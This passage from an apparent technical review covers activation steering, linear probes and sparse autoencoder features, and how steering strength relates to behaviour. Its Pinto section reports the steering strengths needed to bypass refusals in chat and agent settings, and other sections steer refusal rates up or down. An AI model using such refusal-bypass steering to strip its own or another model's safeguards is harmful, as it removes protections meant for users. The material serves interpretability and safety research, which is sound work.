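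The same model often makes up answers to questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated questions about invented and real entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but steering along the mean difference reduced refusals, so the model made up more answers. As in the JSON case, the researchers also built directions from the output matrix. They built the detection direction from words that open a cautious answer, such as "Unfortunately", minus words that open a confident one, and the refusal direction from words such as "No" and "cannot" minus words such as "Yes". The angle between these two directions was about 83° (cosine 0.12), and the mean difference was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.06).

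The figure of 83° may reveal more about the word lists than about the model. The lists for detection and refusal share three words: "I" and "The" play the same role in both, while "It" plays opposite roles. If the vectors for different words were all the same length and at right angles to one another, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

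which is an angle of about 84°. Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models and took the consistency as evidence of a general property of language models. They used the same lists each time, so the overlap could explain much of it. The result for the mean difference does not have this problem, and is the better evidence that a direction can detect invented entities perfectly without producing refusals.

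They tried to repair the failure by rotating the output-matrix detector towards refusal:

$$d(\theta) = \cos\theta\; d_{\text{detect}} + \sin\theta\; d_{\perp}$$

Here *d*<sub>⊥</sub> is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detector. A 15° rotation raised refusals on new questions from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model mistakenly refused only one of the 55 questions about real things.

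This is a substantial improvement over no steering, but the unrotated detector was not tested on the new questions. It was tested in an earlier trial with 20 invented entities. The model refused 12 of them without steering, 17 with the unrotated detector, 18 after a 15° rotation and 16 after a 90° rotation. The 15° rotation therefore added one refusal to the five gained with the unrotated detector. A detector made from cautious opening words can evidently steer towards caution, but the trial is too small to show that rotating it helps.

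Galeone and colleagues also concluded that the angle cannot predict how well a behaviour can be steered. Output format had appeared perfectly aligned because they used one vector in both roles. A direction calculated from activations was nearly at right angles to the one that controls the format, as with invented entities. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity even though its two directions were 78° apart.

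The two behaviours differed in whether the direction that controlled them could also detect them. For output format, the controlling direction had an AUROC of about 1, while for invented entities the refusal direction reached only about 0.7. This suggests a check that takes little compute and reverses the usual order, by first finding a direction that steers and then testing it as a probe. Two behaviours are too few to establish this as a rule.

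*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) shows that the gap for invented entities depends on the direction chosen. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find directions that detect whether a model recognises an entity. Steering along them made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or make up facts about entities it did not know.

Sadeghi and Becker's results for unanswerable questions are also more encouraging. They steered each model along the mean difference between questions it could not answer correctly in six attempts and questions it could. The share of "I don't know" replies rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where the model's wrong answers had varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept repeating the same wrong answer. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe's direction worked about as well as the mean difference. But the models had already declined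 to answer between 68% and 92% of the questions in the unanswerable group, so the direction may represent declining more than ignorance.

If every candidate fails, the researcher can optimise a direction directly for its effect on the output. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses such a direction as a control alongside a probe's direction and the difference between group means. If only the optimised direction works, the problem was how the others were constructed. If it fails too, adding a single vector may not be enough to produce the effect.

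### Steering without a readable answer

Steering can also work where decoding fails. A function vector is the mean difference in activations between prompts that include solved examples of a task and prompts that do not. Adding it can make a model perform the task without examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's antonym, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each task and model, Nadaf compared the steered model's accuracy with how often the logit lens ranked the right answer among the top ten tokens in the unsteered model.

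With a threshold of 10% for both measures, in 10 of the 72 combinations steering worked although the answer was not readable at any layer. The most striking case was country capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%. In three other combinations, the answer was readable but steering did not work.

Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, and it would be surprising if a model of this size rarely had the capital among its ten most likely next tokens after a prompt such as "The capital of France is". The logit lens was scored on one particular token, whereas a steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five output tokens.

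Nadaf also trained small nonlinear probes on the activations. In 5 of the 10 combinations, these recovered the answer clearly better than a control with shuffled labels. Three of the other five concerned the typical colours of objects. So few colours are possible that the control scored at least 88%, which left the probe almost no room to do better.

The more interesting explanation is that a function vector may carry an instruction, such as "give the capital", rather than the answer itself. The remaining layers would then apply the instruction to whichever country the prompt names. When Nadaf converted the vectors into scores for output tokens, hardly any of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were correct answers, even for tasks on which steering was over 90% accurate. Steering also usually worked best in early layers, while answers became readable only in much later layers, if at all. If this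 explanation is right, "Paris" is the wrong feature to probe for. A probe for the task might succeed, since the function vector is itself the average difference between activations with and without demonstrations of the task.

These results also limit the rule, proposed in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, that no steering method can work where even a nonlinear probe fails to recover the concept. The rule is plausible when steering amplifies something the model already represents. But steering can also supply information that the prompt lacked, such as which task to perform, and later layers may be able to use it. Steering at an early layer is therefore still worth trying when a probe fails there.

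## Sorting dictionary features by what activates them and what they change

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies thousands of further candidate directions without any labelled examples. Its encoder converts each activation *x* into a long list *a* of feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

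The function *σ* sets values below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features, so only a few are active on each token. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes versions with 16,384 features per layer.

A feature's row of *W*<sub>enc</sub> determines when the feature is active, so it works like a probe. Its column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction the feature adds to the reconstructed activation, and the direction used for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Someone who already has a probe can look for features that are active on its positive examples and inactive on its negative ones.

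### What a feature's label describes

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and having a language model describe what those texts have in common. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, has labels such as "currency and exchange rates". Such a label describes only the encoder's half of the feature. Like a probe's accuracy, it does not depend on the later layers, so it is evidence of detection but not of any effect.

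Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared what activates features in Gemma-2-2B with the words those features promote when amplified. Among the 215 features with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions meant the same thing for only 29%. For 64%, the meanings were different but related. One such feature was active on text about tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. For the remaining 7%, there was no apparent connection, as with a feature that was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". A language model helped sort the pairs, and the exact shares depend on what counts as the same meaning.

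More detailed statistics about activations would not close this gap. Suppose two features are always active together and equally strongly, but the later layers use only the second. The first predicts the output just as well, yet pushing activations along it does not change the output, and we could not tell from any amount of ordinary text which one matters. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally that if a push moves activations in a direction in which the observed examples do not vary, those examples cannot determine the size or sign of its effect.

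The gradient of the output can supply the missing information, and computing it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested it on four models. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear fit to the observed activations. The fit used only the last token, so it predicted no change for many features that were active earlier in the prompt, and these counted as errors. For steering, the gradient predicted the effect well up to about the feature's largest natural activation. At five times that strength, its prediction was usually off by more than half.

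### Input and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed two scores for sorting features. Both use the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder direction.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each where its activation peaks:

$$\text{input score} = \frac{\text{number of these peak tokens that are on the list}}{\text{number of peak tokens}}$$

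For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strongly amplifying the feature. In each run they find the listed token that the model ranks highest and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\text{rank of the token}}{\text{size of the vocabulary}}\right) \times \text{probability of the token}$$

The output score is *P* with the feature amplified minus *P* without it. The rank makes little difference in practice, because a token with a probability of at least 0.01 must be among the top 100 of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, which makes the first factor almost exactly 1. The output score is therefore close to the rise in the probability of the best token on the list.

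Two of their examples have opposite scores.

| | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Story beginning "She saw", moderate strength | mentions a teacher | describes a girl's messy hair |
| Same story, excessive strength | repeats "school" | repeats "hair" |

The "primary" feature does affect the output. When amplified enough, it makes the model continue as though the previous word had been "primary", which explains the repeated "school". Its output score is near zero because the list contains forms of the word "primary", whereas the feature promotes words that follow "primary". In Shafran and Geva's terms, the feature's effect has capacity but poor alignment with the listed tokens.

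The input score measures whether a feature is active on the same words that its decoder favours, so a feature can be an excellent detector and still score 0. The "hair" feature scores 0 because the tokens it is active on are not words for hair. They may be the words that come just before "hair", since the model predicts the next token.

### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features typically had high input scores and near-zero output scores. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, which may lower the output scores there. However, it produced coherent token lists for many features even in the first two layers.

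Very few features had both high input and high output scores. One exception, in layer 18 of the smaller model, was active on "contact" and had an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Such features are rare because the definitions usually require a feature to be active on a word and also promote that word as the next one, and ordinary text seldom repeats a word immediately. Their rarity is therefore weak evidence that detection and steering need different features.

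The output score predicted which features would steer. Without filtering, 20 tokens of steered text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. For features with output scores above 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Choosing only features from late layers gave about 0.8, so the score adds information beyond depth. However, this test counts tokens from the same list that the output score uses, so a benchmark with independent judgements of the text is stricter.

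### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) ranks methods separately for detection and steering. It takes 500 concepts from SAE labels for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, a method has to distinguish passages that contain the concept from passages that do not, some of which use the same word in another sense. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researcher pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

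| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only for steering | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
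| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Three methods that retrain the model were tested only on steering, where they scored between 0.615 and 0.741, below prompting and above ReFT-r1. The linear probe ranked second of 12 for detection and eleventh of 12 for steering. The mean difference detected concepts as well as the linear probe did and steered more than twice as well, as expected from the previous section. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, so vocabulary may account for much of the high detection scores.

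The two rows for SAE features are the most useful for choosing among features. Selecting the feature that best separated labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered steering, from 0.165 to 0.157.

### Results since AxBench

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
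|---|---|---|
| SAE score reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Their own run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Their own run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the gain as two- to threefold, comparing their filtered scores with those in AxBench. The gain over their own unfiltered run was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Filtering removes the concepts whose features fail, so the higher average does not mean any particular concept became easier to steer.

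The output-score filter did not help everywhere. Liu and colleagues applied it to layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and averaged the steering scores they got when keeping different shares of the features. Their own method, in which a language model judged descriptions of each feature's inputs and outputs, scored 23% higher than no filter and 31% higher than the output-score filter. By these figures, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than keeping every feature.

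Better labels may matter more than filtering. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags people gave posts on Stack Exchange forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. On several forums these features steered about as well as LoRA, one of the retraining methods in AxBench, but overall they steered less well than prompting. Requiring a minimum output score helped only modestly. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as in AxBench, so the improvement came from the choice of features and labels. It is therefore possible to find features that steer by using activation alone, at least among the best matches for common topics.

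Prompting no longer leads AxBench. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained vectors to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations at every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token. At layer 20, their method scored 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger, compared with AxBench's 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the instructions. Retraining has also improved. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. The 2025 ranking of steering methods is therefore out of date, but none of these results shows that an ordinary probe's direction is good for steering.

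### The smallest strength that works

After sorting the features, a researcher still has to decide how hard to push. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, looked for the smallest steering strength that makes a model refuse noticeably more often. They chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that changed the output when amplified. They then steered with each feature at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 and defined its threshold as

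$$\alpha^* = \text{smallest strength that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points}$$

They compared this threshold with how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is, measured by the average cosine between its decoder direction and the 50 most similar ones. Calculating this average requires only the SAE's weights, with no steering. A negative correlation means that features in crowded neighbourhoods needed less steering.

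| Model and layer | Features that never reached the threshold | Rank correlation among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 12% | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 27% | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 3% | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 46% | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0% | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0% | −0.22 |

The link disappeared among the responsive features in Qwen3-8B and at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where strong steering made much of the text incoherent. Even where the link was strongest, it helped rank features but hardly predicted their thresholds. Most thresholds in Gemma-2-2B were 2, 3 or 5, so there was little detail to predict. The automatic refusal check also missed more than 40% of refusals.

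Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing an activation along one direction also moves it along neighbouring directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, a push of 3 along the first moves the activation by 1.2 along the second. When the neighbours also promote refusal, their effects add up. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as well aligned with a general refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. But that refusal direction was the average of the selected features' own directions, so features with many close neighbours would tend to have well-aligned neighbours anyway.

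In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) used such neighbours deliberately. They steered with many features at once and replaced some of those chosen by activation statistics with close neighbours of the top-ranked ones. Success rates rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them. Activation statistics had apparently missed a few useful features.

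### Why the threshold measures potency

A threshold like *α*\* is the dose needed for a fixed effect, so it measures potency and reveals little about how large the effect can become. Suppose the rise in refusals follows the same kind of curve as a simple drug response, with maximum *M* and half that maximum at strength *h*:

$$\text{rise} = \frac{M\alpha}{\alpha + h}$$

| | Feature P | Feature Q |
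|---|---|---|
| Maximum rise *M* | 15 points | 80 points |
| Half-maximum strength *h* | 1 | 21 |
| Threshold *α*\* for a 10-point rise | 2 | 3 |
| Rise at strength 20 | 14 points | 39 points |

Feature P has the lower threshold and would count as easier to steer, although feature Q can change behaviour far more. Telling them apart requires measuring a full steering curve. Real curves often fall again at high strengths as the text becomes incoherent.

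The threshold also depends on conditions unrelated to the feature's own influence, such as how often the model already refuses and how many neighbouring features the steering also activates. A feature that never reaches the threshold may need stronger steering, or its maximum effect may be below 10 points. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, the features that failed to reach the threshold still lowered refusals when Khan and colleagues steered strongly in the opposite direction.

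## Measuring the response across steering strengths

A full steering curve lets a researcher compare two directions, or one direction in two settings.

### Running a sweep

The measured response should be a behaviour, such as the share of requests the model refuses. The probe's own reading is unsuitable because steering along the probe's direction raises it automatically. With a yes-or-no judgement on each of 200 prompts, the standard error of the rate is at most 3.5 percentage points.

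The strengths have to cover the range in which the response changes. Pinto, who compared steering in chat and agent settings, required at least five strengths that spanned at least a fourfold range and lay on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of 25 pairs of sweeps from an earlier study met this rule. In a pair that came close, Llama-3.1-8B refused 72% of requests at strength 4 and none at 8, 12, 16 or 32. The drop occurred between 4 and 8, where there were no measurements, so more strengths above 8 would not have helped locate the midpoint. It is therefore best to find the transition with a few coarse runs before choosing the final strengths.

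Negative strengths are a useful check. If a behaviour becomes more common at both −5 and +5, the steering is probably just disturbing the model. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) steered a model between two kinds of graph described in its prompt, using nine strengths from −5 to 5. The controls were random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels.

Random controls should include several directions at every strength. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, tested randomly chosen planes. Behaviour hardly changed in five of the six models, but it changed erratically in Qwen2.5-3B. A researcher who had tested only one random plane on that model could have mistaken a chance result for a real effect.

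The share of coherent answers should be plotted separately against steering strength. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a strength at which behaviour flips, a range that works best, and a strength at which the text collapses. Some side effects are harder to classify. For example, strong emotion steering made Qwen2.5 models write about the intended emotion in Chinese, so a count of English emotion words would miss the effect.

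The final step is to fit a curve to the measurements, for example

$$\text{response} = b + \frac{t - b}{1 + e^{-k(\alpha - m)}}$$

where *b* and *t* are the levels at the two ends, *m* is the midpoint and *k* is the steepness. The difference *t* − *b* is the maximum effect.

### The theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what shape to expect. They analysed a simplified model that has one activation for each context and converts it into token scores with a single matrix. They assumed that every token belongs to exactly one concept and that training has been perfect. Steering along the mean difference then changes the probability of token *z* from *p*<sub>0</sub>(*z*) to

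$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

*M*(*z*) is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after contexts without the concept. The slope of this formula at *α* = 0 is Shafran and Geva's approximation for a small push.

Suppose the concept is joy, and the next word can only be "ecstatic" (*M* = 2), "happy" (*M* = 1) or "the" (*M* = 0).

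| Strength | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 6% | 22% | 72% | 28% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% | 41% | 59% |
| 3 | 58% | 29% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 93% | 6% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

As steering toward joy gets stronger, the word "happy" first becomes more likely, then less likely as "ecstatic" replaces it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of most tokens rise and fall in this way, although the concept's total probability keeps rising. A researcher who tracked only "happy" would wrongly conclude that strong steering makes joyful words less likely overall.

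The concept's total probability *P* follows

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = r + \nu(\alpha)$$

where *r* is its log-odds without steering and *ν* is a term that starts at zero and grows with the strength. If *ν* grows at a constant rate *k*, then *P* reaches one half at a strength of

$$m = -\frac{r}{k}$$

With *k* = 1, the midpoint is 2.2 for a prompt where the behaviour has a 10% probability without steering, and 4.6 for one where that probability is 1%. The direction and the layers that read it are the same in both cases.

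The midpoint is therefore a potency, like a drug's *EC*<sub>50</sub>. It depends on the starting probability of the behaviour and on every layer between the steered layer and the output, so it does not isolate how strongly the next layers respond to the direction, which would be the nearest equivalent of affinity. It also depends on the vector's length, halving when the length doubles.

The theory also describes the cost of steering. For small strengths, the model's average loss on ordinary text (how badly it predicts the next token) rises by

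$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \times \text{average variance of } M$$

so doubling the strength quadruples the damage. In this simplified model, the variance of *M* is the square of what Shafran and Geva call capacity. A direction that changes the output more per unit of strength therefore also does more damage per unit.

Real models rescale activations before each layer uses them, so at very large strengths the added vector dominates the rest of the activation. The output then no longer depends on the prompt, and results at those strengths provide no evidence about how the model answers questions.

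Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts. At each strength, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped. The main exceptions were cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. As predicted, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large strengths. The theory was less successful at identifying which tokens would dominate, except when they steered at the final layer.

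### What the maximum can show

In the simplified model, strong enough steering along the mean difference always brings the concept's probability close to 100%, so there are no partial agonists. In a real model, a maximum of 60% could mean that steering along the direction can't raise the probability any further, or that the text became incoherent before the curve levelled off. The coherence curve helps tell these cases apart.

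A refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, so two directions that both reach 98% may still differ greatly in efficacy, as drugs X and Y did. Measuring the log-odds of refusing avoids this problem because log-odds have no upper limit.

### The same direction in chat and in an agent

Pinto's study shows how much a measurement at one strength can miss. It steered six models along a refusal direction, either to induce refusals or to bypass them. It ran each sweep both in ordinary chat and in an agent format in which the model reasons, calls dummy tools and reads their results. Each sweep used 200 tasks, with identical task instructions in both settings.

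| Model | Aim of steering | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Ratio of midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | induce refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | induce refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | induce refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | induce refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | bypass refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | bypass refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |

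Two further cases, one from OLMo-2-7B and one from Starling-7B, failed a validity check. Steering strengths are not comparable between models, partly because their activations differ in length. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) also found that these differences affect the strength needed. Dividing by each model's typical activation length reduced the spread of the chat midpoints from 479-fold to 22-fold, which is still too wide for a common scale. The ratio of midpoints within one model avoids this problem.

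The agent format raised Llama's midpoint by 21% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 37%. An earlier study by Pinto had summarised each model by a single ratio, the steering effect as an agent divided by the effect in chat. This ratio was 1.00 for Llama at strength 9, and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B when it was steered towards refusal at strength 53. These ratios hide the shifts in midpoint and make steering appear to work equally well in both settings and both models.

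The ratios are close to 1 because both strengths were well above the curves' midpoints, in the range where the curves had nearly levelled off. At other strengths, Llama's ratio was as low as 0.067 and Qwen's as high as 10. All five cases in this part of the analysis had a ratio above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so whether the agent format appears to amplify or weaken steering depends on the strength tested.

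Llama is the only model whose midpoint clearly rose, with a 95% interval of 0.78 to 1.27 for the increase. This result is fragile. Under a stricter rule that drops the highest strengths, the estimate was 1.35 with an interval of −0.03 to 1.59, which is not statistically significant.

Pinto tested several simpler explanations for the shifts. The agent prompt produced activations 9% to 14% shorter than the chat prompt did, so a given push was larger relative to them. That should lower the midpoint in every model, but Llama's rose. In Llama, a given strength also moved the activations about 19% further in the agent setting, and correcting for this doubled Llama's shift.

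The chat prompt also contained an instruction that encouraged compliance, while the agent prompt did not. By the log-odds formula, removing such an instruction should make refusals more likely even without steering and so lower the midpoint for inducing them, which would fit the fall in Qwen's midpoint from 33.0 to 20.6. But removing it should also make refusals harder to bypass, and Qwen's midpoint for bypassing them fell too, so the instruction cannot explain both results.

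The fitted maxima in chat and agent settings differed by at most 0.013 in all six valid cases. Steering had driven refusal rates close to their limits, so Pinto does not conclude from this that efficacy was equal. The study uses the phrase "coherent efficacy" only for whether the output remains coherent at a given strength, which is closer to the absence of side effects than to efficacy in the pharmacological sense.

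### An artefact and some failed predictions

One of the two excluded cases shows why coherence matters. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B to induce refusals, the fitted midpoint rose from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent setting, which would have been the largest relative increase in the study. The analysis counted only coherent answers. At strength 30, the agent answered about 23% of the tasks coherently, and nearly all of those answers were refusals. At strength 43, only two of its 200 answers were coherent, and the measured effect was zero.

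The program therefore fitted a falling curve instead of a rising one, with its midpoint between these two strengths. It also gave the last point the most weight, because the software could not calculate that point's error and used the smallest value allowed. The strength at which the measured response first crossed one half gave a shift in the opposite direction, a fall of 3.6. Neither estimate is reliable. Plotting the coherent share next to the response would have shown the problem before any fitting.

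Several predictions that Pinto had registered in advance failed. The most important concerned a method for forecasting the shift from measurements made before the model generates any text. The method had ranked the first four models perfectly, then the first five. For Gemma-3-12B, it predicted that steering would need more strength in the agent setting, but the midpoint was 38% lower. Perfect rankings of four or five models were weak evidence that the method worked.

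Pinto had also expected that the ratio of effects would be impossible to calculate in some cases, but it could be calculated in all of them. Pinto's third prediction was that a ratio measured at one strength would be compatible with no shift in three cases, but this was true in only two. A single measurement can therefore sometimes show that a shift has occurred, but not how large it is.

Someone who calibrates steering in chat and then uses it in an agent has to repeat the sweep in the agent.

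### A counterpart of receptor inactivation

Furchgott distinguished drugs with similar dose-response curves by destroying some of the receptors and measuring the curves again. The corresponding experiment on a language model would be to partly disable the components that read a direction and repeat the sweep of steering strengths. No published study appears to have done this while measuring a behavioural response, although several have done parts of it.

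In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) identified the components that read a refusal direction. About 10% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the direction's effect. They then blocked the direction's influence on different components. Attention moves information between tokens. Its scores determine which tokens to draw on, and its values determine what to copy. The other main components, MLPs, process each token separately. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the steered models refused.

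| Influence blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| On attention scores | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| On attention values | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Directly on MLPs | 71% | 47% | 38% |

The direction works mainly through attention values and MLPs, so those are the components to block. Because Cheng and colleagues used only one strength for each model, the table doesn't show whether stronger steering would have restored the refusals. Blocking shifted the response curve to the right if stronger steering would have restored them, and lowered the curve's maximum if not.

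*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) came closer. It added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Some features in later layers normally promote the answer "No", and many earlier features suppress them when a vector is present. The researchers disabled increasing shares of the earlier features and each time measured the activation of one "No" feature across a range of strengths. At strength 4, disabling all the earlier features roughly doubled that activation. These curves show the effect of removing features that respond to the vector, but they measure an internal feature rather than behaviour. The paper also measured how often the model detected the vector at strengths from 1 to 8, but with all the features intact. It measured detection with features disabled only at strength 4, where resetting fewer than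 200 "No" features to their unsteered values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) measured behaviour at different steering strengths in pruned models. In a seven-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights removed, changing the strength from −2 to +2 raised the share of programming problems on which the model finished its answer from 1.8% to 57.9%. The effect was smaller in models with little or no pruning. But pruning weakens the entire model, including whatever determines how often it finishes without steering, so these curves don't isolate the components that read the direction.

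A more direct experiment would subtract the steering vector from the inputs to a random share of the attention values and MLPs after the steering layer, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The researcher would vary the steering strength with all, half and a tenth of these components still receiving the vector, and measure coherence each time.

The log-odds formula gives a prediction to compare with the results. If every reader contributes in proportion to the steering strength, keeping only a fraction *q* of them reduces the rate from *k* to *qk* and moves the midpoint to −*r*/(*qk*). The table assumes that the behaviour has a starting probability of 1%, that *k* is 1, and that the text collapses above strength 12.

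| Readers receiving the vector | Midpoint | Probability at strength 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.6 | 99.9% |
| Half | 9.2 | 80% |
| A tenth | 46 | 3% |

Under this assumption, more strength can always make up for lost readers, and the highest usable response falls only because the text becomes incoherent before the strength is high enough. If the readers saturate instead, the curve will level off at a lower maximum while the text is still coherent. Two directions with identical curves in the intact model could then have different curves after readers are lost, as drugs X and Y did after the loss of receptors. The experiment would measure a direction's spare reading capacity for one behaviour. It would not give an affinity, for much the same reason that Furchgott's method does not give an agonist's true affinity.

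The readers are also less passive than receptors. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gradually switched off the attention components that GPT-2 small mainly uses to identify which of two people a sentence refers to. Removing them entirely lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 9%, from 2.58 to 2.36, while the output of known backup components grew by 15%. The small drop resembles spare capacity, but spare receptors don't need to change in this way to compensate for lost ones.

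*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation for such small losses. In the same task, it found components that already oppose the main ones in the intact model. Removing a main component also reduces the opposition to it, so the output changes less than expected even if no other component has taken over its function.

The result also depends on which readers are blocked. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at around layer 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. Blocking the readers in only a few early layers would therefore leave the vector available to many others. Some of the effect may also bypass the readers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a vector added just before the last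 layer of a Qwen model acted partly through the output matrix itself. The researcher could measure this part by running a sweep with every reader blocked, then subtract it from the other curves.

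## Testing whether the model relies on the feature

Steering shows that pushing activations along a direction can change behaviour, but the model may not use that direction without steering. To test this, a researcher removes the feature from the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes. An antagonist gives similar information about a receptor, because on its own it has an effect only if a natural messenger is already acting there.

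### Removing a direction

The simplest method is the ablation described earlier, also called projecting out a direction. For a unit vector *v*, it gives

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

The reading along *v* is then zero for every example, but zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose the reading is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures how far an intervention moves such a reading with

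$$\lambda = \frac{r' - m}{r - m}$$

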